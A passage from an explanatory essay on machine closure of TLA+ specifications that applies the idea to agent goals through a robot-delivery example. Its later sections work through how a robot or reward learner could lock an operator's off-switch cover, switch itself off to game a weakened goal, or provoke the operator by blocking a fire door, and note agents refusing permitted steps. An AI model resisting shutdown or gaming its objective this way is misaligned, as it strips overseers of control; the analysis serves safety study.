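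Suppose the original system must also satisfy WF(Next), where Next describes its steps without p. The system must then keep sending forever. With this condition, the specification without p is machine closed, because the system can always send another integer. Once p is added, a prefix in which p becomes ∞ has no continuation that satisfies the condition, so the requirement to keep sending also rules out predicting ∞.

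The theorem that fairness conditions exclude no prefix does not apply here, because the program with the prophecy variable no longer allows every step of Next. For example, when p has predicted 5, the program cannot send 7. Lamport observes in his book that prophecy variables often make impossible predictions in practice, usually because allowing such predictions is easier than eliminating them.

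A history variable on its own does not cause this problem, although the 1991 reply mentions history variables together with prophecy variables. A history variable only records what has happened. The extended program can do whatever the original program can do next, while updating the record, so every original continuation still exists.

Such proofs also replace the variables of the abstract specification with expressions in the variables of the detailed one, and this step can destroy closure too. Suppose the abstract map lets the robot go from the hall to the lab either directly or through a lift and then a landing. With the goal "eventually reach the lab", this specification is machine closed. The detailed program stores the robot's position as a number r. In the proof, 0 stands for the dock, 1 for the hall, 2 for the lift, and any other number for the lab. The program uses only the direct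 route, so r goes from 0 to 1 to 3.

No value of r represents the landing. After the substitution, the abstract specification still allows r to change from 1 to 2, but the robot would then have to pass through the landing, so the prefix 0, 1, 2 has no correct continuation. The program never sets r to 2, so the proof succeeds even though the substituted specification is not machine closed.

This supports the claim that such specifications will keep appearing in proofs, but it is no reason to write them deliberately. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* points out that nobody has to implement the specification that contains the prophecy variable. That specification exists only to check the original one.

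Abadi and colleagues also relied on a 1988 theorem that guarantees, under certain conditions, that suitable extra variables exist for a proof. The theorem requires the detailed specification, but not the abstract one, to be machine closed, because the extra variables belong to the list of permitted steps. If that list allowed every step and left all the restrictions to the liveness part, no added variable could turn those steps into steps of the abstract system.

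Even the requirement on the detailed specification is unnecessary for this purpose. Lamport later proved a similar theorem that makes no assumption about how that specification's liveness part relates to its safety part. The proof adds one variable that records the entire past and another that predicts the entire infinite future. Lamport notes that this does not show how to construct a proof in practice, but it means the case for machine closure now depends mainly on what a specification is for.

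### "What" and "how" specifications

In a message to the TLA+ mailing list, Lamport (2020) divided specifications into those that describe what a system does and those that describe how it does it. Ideally, an engineer writes both and verifies that the second implements the first. He believed that most industrial specifications described the "how", and that their users checked them only against invariants and simple liveness properties.

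A "how" specification should be machine closed, because otherwise it does not fully describe how the system works. If the liveness part forbids some of the robot's listed moves, a programmer implementing the robot from that list has to work out which ones before writing any code. Lamport's book adds that programming languages cannot express a liveness property that is not a fairness property. A programmer can write code that waits for a flag or takes the next step, but cannot write an instruction to avoid whatever would make the goal unattainable.

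For a "what" specification, machine closure does not matter in principle, and Lamport advises choosing whichever version is easiest to understand, which is usually a machine-closed one. He knows of no way to characterise the exceptions. He asks only that nobody write a specification that is not machine-closed by accident, because an accidental one is probably wrong.

His tone has become more cautious since 1991. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* calls the cases where such a specification is best "extremely rare", and in his book he recommends almost always avoiding such specifications. In practice, this is close to what Dederichs and Weber recommended. The remaining disagreement is over whether the recommendation should be a rule or advice with exceptions, and serializability is a good reason to allow exceptions. An author who keeps such a specification can help readers by stating next to it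 which steps the liveness part forbids.

### Which kind is an agent's objective?

Lamport was writing about programs, but his distinction also applies to the goals people give to agents. "Eventually reach the lab" is a "what" specification because it describes a result and leaves the route open, so it does not have to form a machine-closed pair with the map. Someone or something still has to turn it into a way of acting, by synthesis, by learning or by hand, and the hidden prohibitions take effect then.

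A designer who treats the objective as a "what" specification should therefore compute its closure and check whether each prohibition is wanted. A capable agent will tend to respect all of them, including those that nobody had in mind. The first sign of an overlooked prohibition may be that the agent refuses to take a step that the list permits, or prevents someone else from taking one.

The answer changes if the agent or its monitor uses the safety part to decide, step by step, which actions are acceptable. The list of moves is then a "how" specification and must include ¬basement W lab. If the environment makes moves too, the robot also needs a strategy from every permitted prefix.

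### An operator who can switch the robot off

A hidden prohibition can also apply to a person. Suppose the building has no basement, but an operator can switch the robot off after any of its moves, and off is permanent. Let S describe this system, and let the goal again be "eventually reach the lab". If the operator switches the robot off in the hall before its first delivery, no continuation satisfies the goal, so

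C(S ∧ F lab) = S ∧ (¬off W lab).

This has the same form as the basement rule, but it forbids a step that the operator takes. Under the specification, a behaviour is correct only if nobody switches the robot off before it has delivered.

An obvious check for human control does not detect this. Lamport expresses one meaning of "it is always possible for users to enter input" as the requirement that the input action is enabled in every reachable state. For the switch, this means that the operator's action must be enabled as long as the robot is on. S ∧ F lab satisfies this requirement, because "enabled" means only that a suitable next state exists. Yet no behaviour in S ∧ F lab contains that action before a delivery. The reviewer has to check instead that every prefix ending with the operator's action has a correct continuation.

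Writing the prohibition into the safety part would make the pair machine closed without changing the correct behaviours. This repair was best for the basement, but it is wrong here because an engineer who implemented the rule would have to disable the switch until the first delivery.

The robot may be able to enforce the prohibition itself. Suppose one of its moves is to lock the cover of the switch, which prevents the operator from using the switch afterwards. The robot starts in the dock and moves first. If it drives to the hall with the cover unlocked, the operator may switch it off before it reaches the lab, so it can guarantee a delivery only by locking the cover first. The winning region then contains the starting state, but no undelivered state that the robot can reach by driving off with the cover unlocked. A shield built from this region would block every first move except locking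 the cover.

A learning robot can arrive at the same behaviour. Suppose the operator switches an unlocked robot off with probability 0.1 after each move before delivery, and the learner gets a reward of 1 on reaching the lab, discounted by a factor of γ per move. Driving there directly takes two moves and is worth 0.9γ². Locking the cover first takes three moves and is worth γ³, so the learner locks the cover whenever γ is above 0.9. With γ = 0.99, for example, driving directly is worth 0.882 and locking first is worth 0.970.

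AI safety researchers study such incentives as the shutdown problem. Calling the example a failure of machine closure is an inference from the definition.

Weakening the goal to F (lab ∨ off) removes the prohibition. Whatever the operator has done, the robot has then either met its goal or can still reach the lab. But if the robot can also switch itself off, it can satisfy this goal without leaving the dock. A learner that gets a reward of 1 for meeting the goal would switch itself off, because that takes one move and the lab is two moves away. Replacing the goal with a fairness condition on the robot's driving would not help, since a robot that is off cannot drive and so satisfies the condition.

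Adjusting the reward for being switched off does not solve the problem either. Let this reward be r, and ignore discounting. Driving directly to the lab is then worth 0.9 + 0.1r to the robot, locking the cover first is worth 1, and switching itself off is worth r. The robot does best to lock the cover if r is below 1 and to switch itself off if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, all three choices have the same value, so the robot has no reason to interfere with the switch, but also no reason to deliver anything.

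Separating the two matters is more reliable. The goal can make an exception for a robot that has been switched off, while the safety part forbids the robot from locking the cover or switching itself off. The specification must then record who took each step, as Abadi and Lamport's model of systems and environments does. The table compares the results.

| Behaviour | F lab | F (lab ∨ off) | F (lab ∨ off), with both acts forbidden |
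|---|---|---|---|
| the operator switches the robot off before it delivers | incorrect | correct | correct |
| the robot switches itself off in the dock | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| the robot locks the cover, then delivers | correct | correct | incorrect |
| the robot waits in the hall forever | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

The specification in the last column is machine closed, and both new rules restrict only the robot. From every permitted prefix, the robot can also satisfy the specification whatever the operator does, by driving to the lab unless the operator stops it. It cannot just wait for the operator to switch it off, because the operator may never do so.

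The rules cover only the two acts they name. The robot may still meet its goal without a delivery if it can annoy the operator into using the switch, for example by blocking a fire door. A strategy that has to work against every operator cannot rely on this, since the operator might ignore the blocked door. But a learner that has observed how the operator usually reacts will exploit that reaction if the reward for being switched off comes sooner than the reward for reaching the lab. The designer then needs another rule against blocking fire doors, and can write such rules only for the provocations they have thought of.
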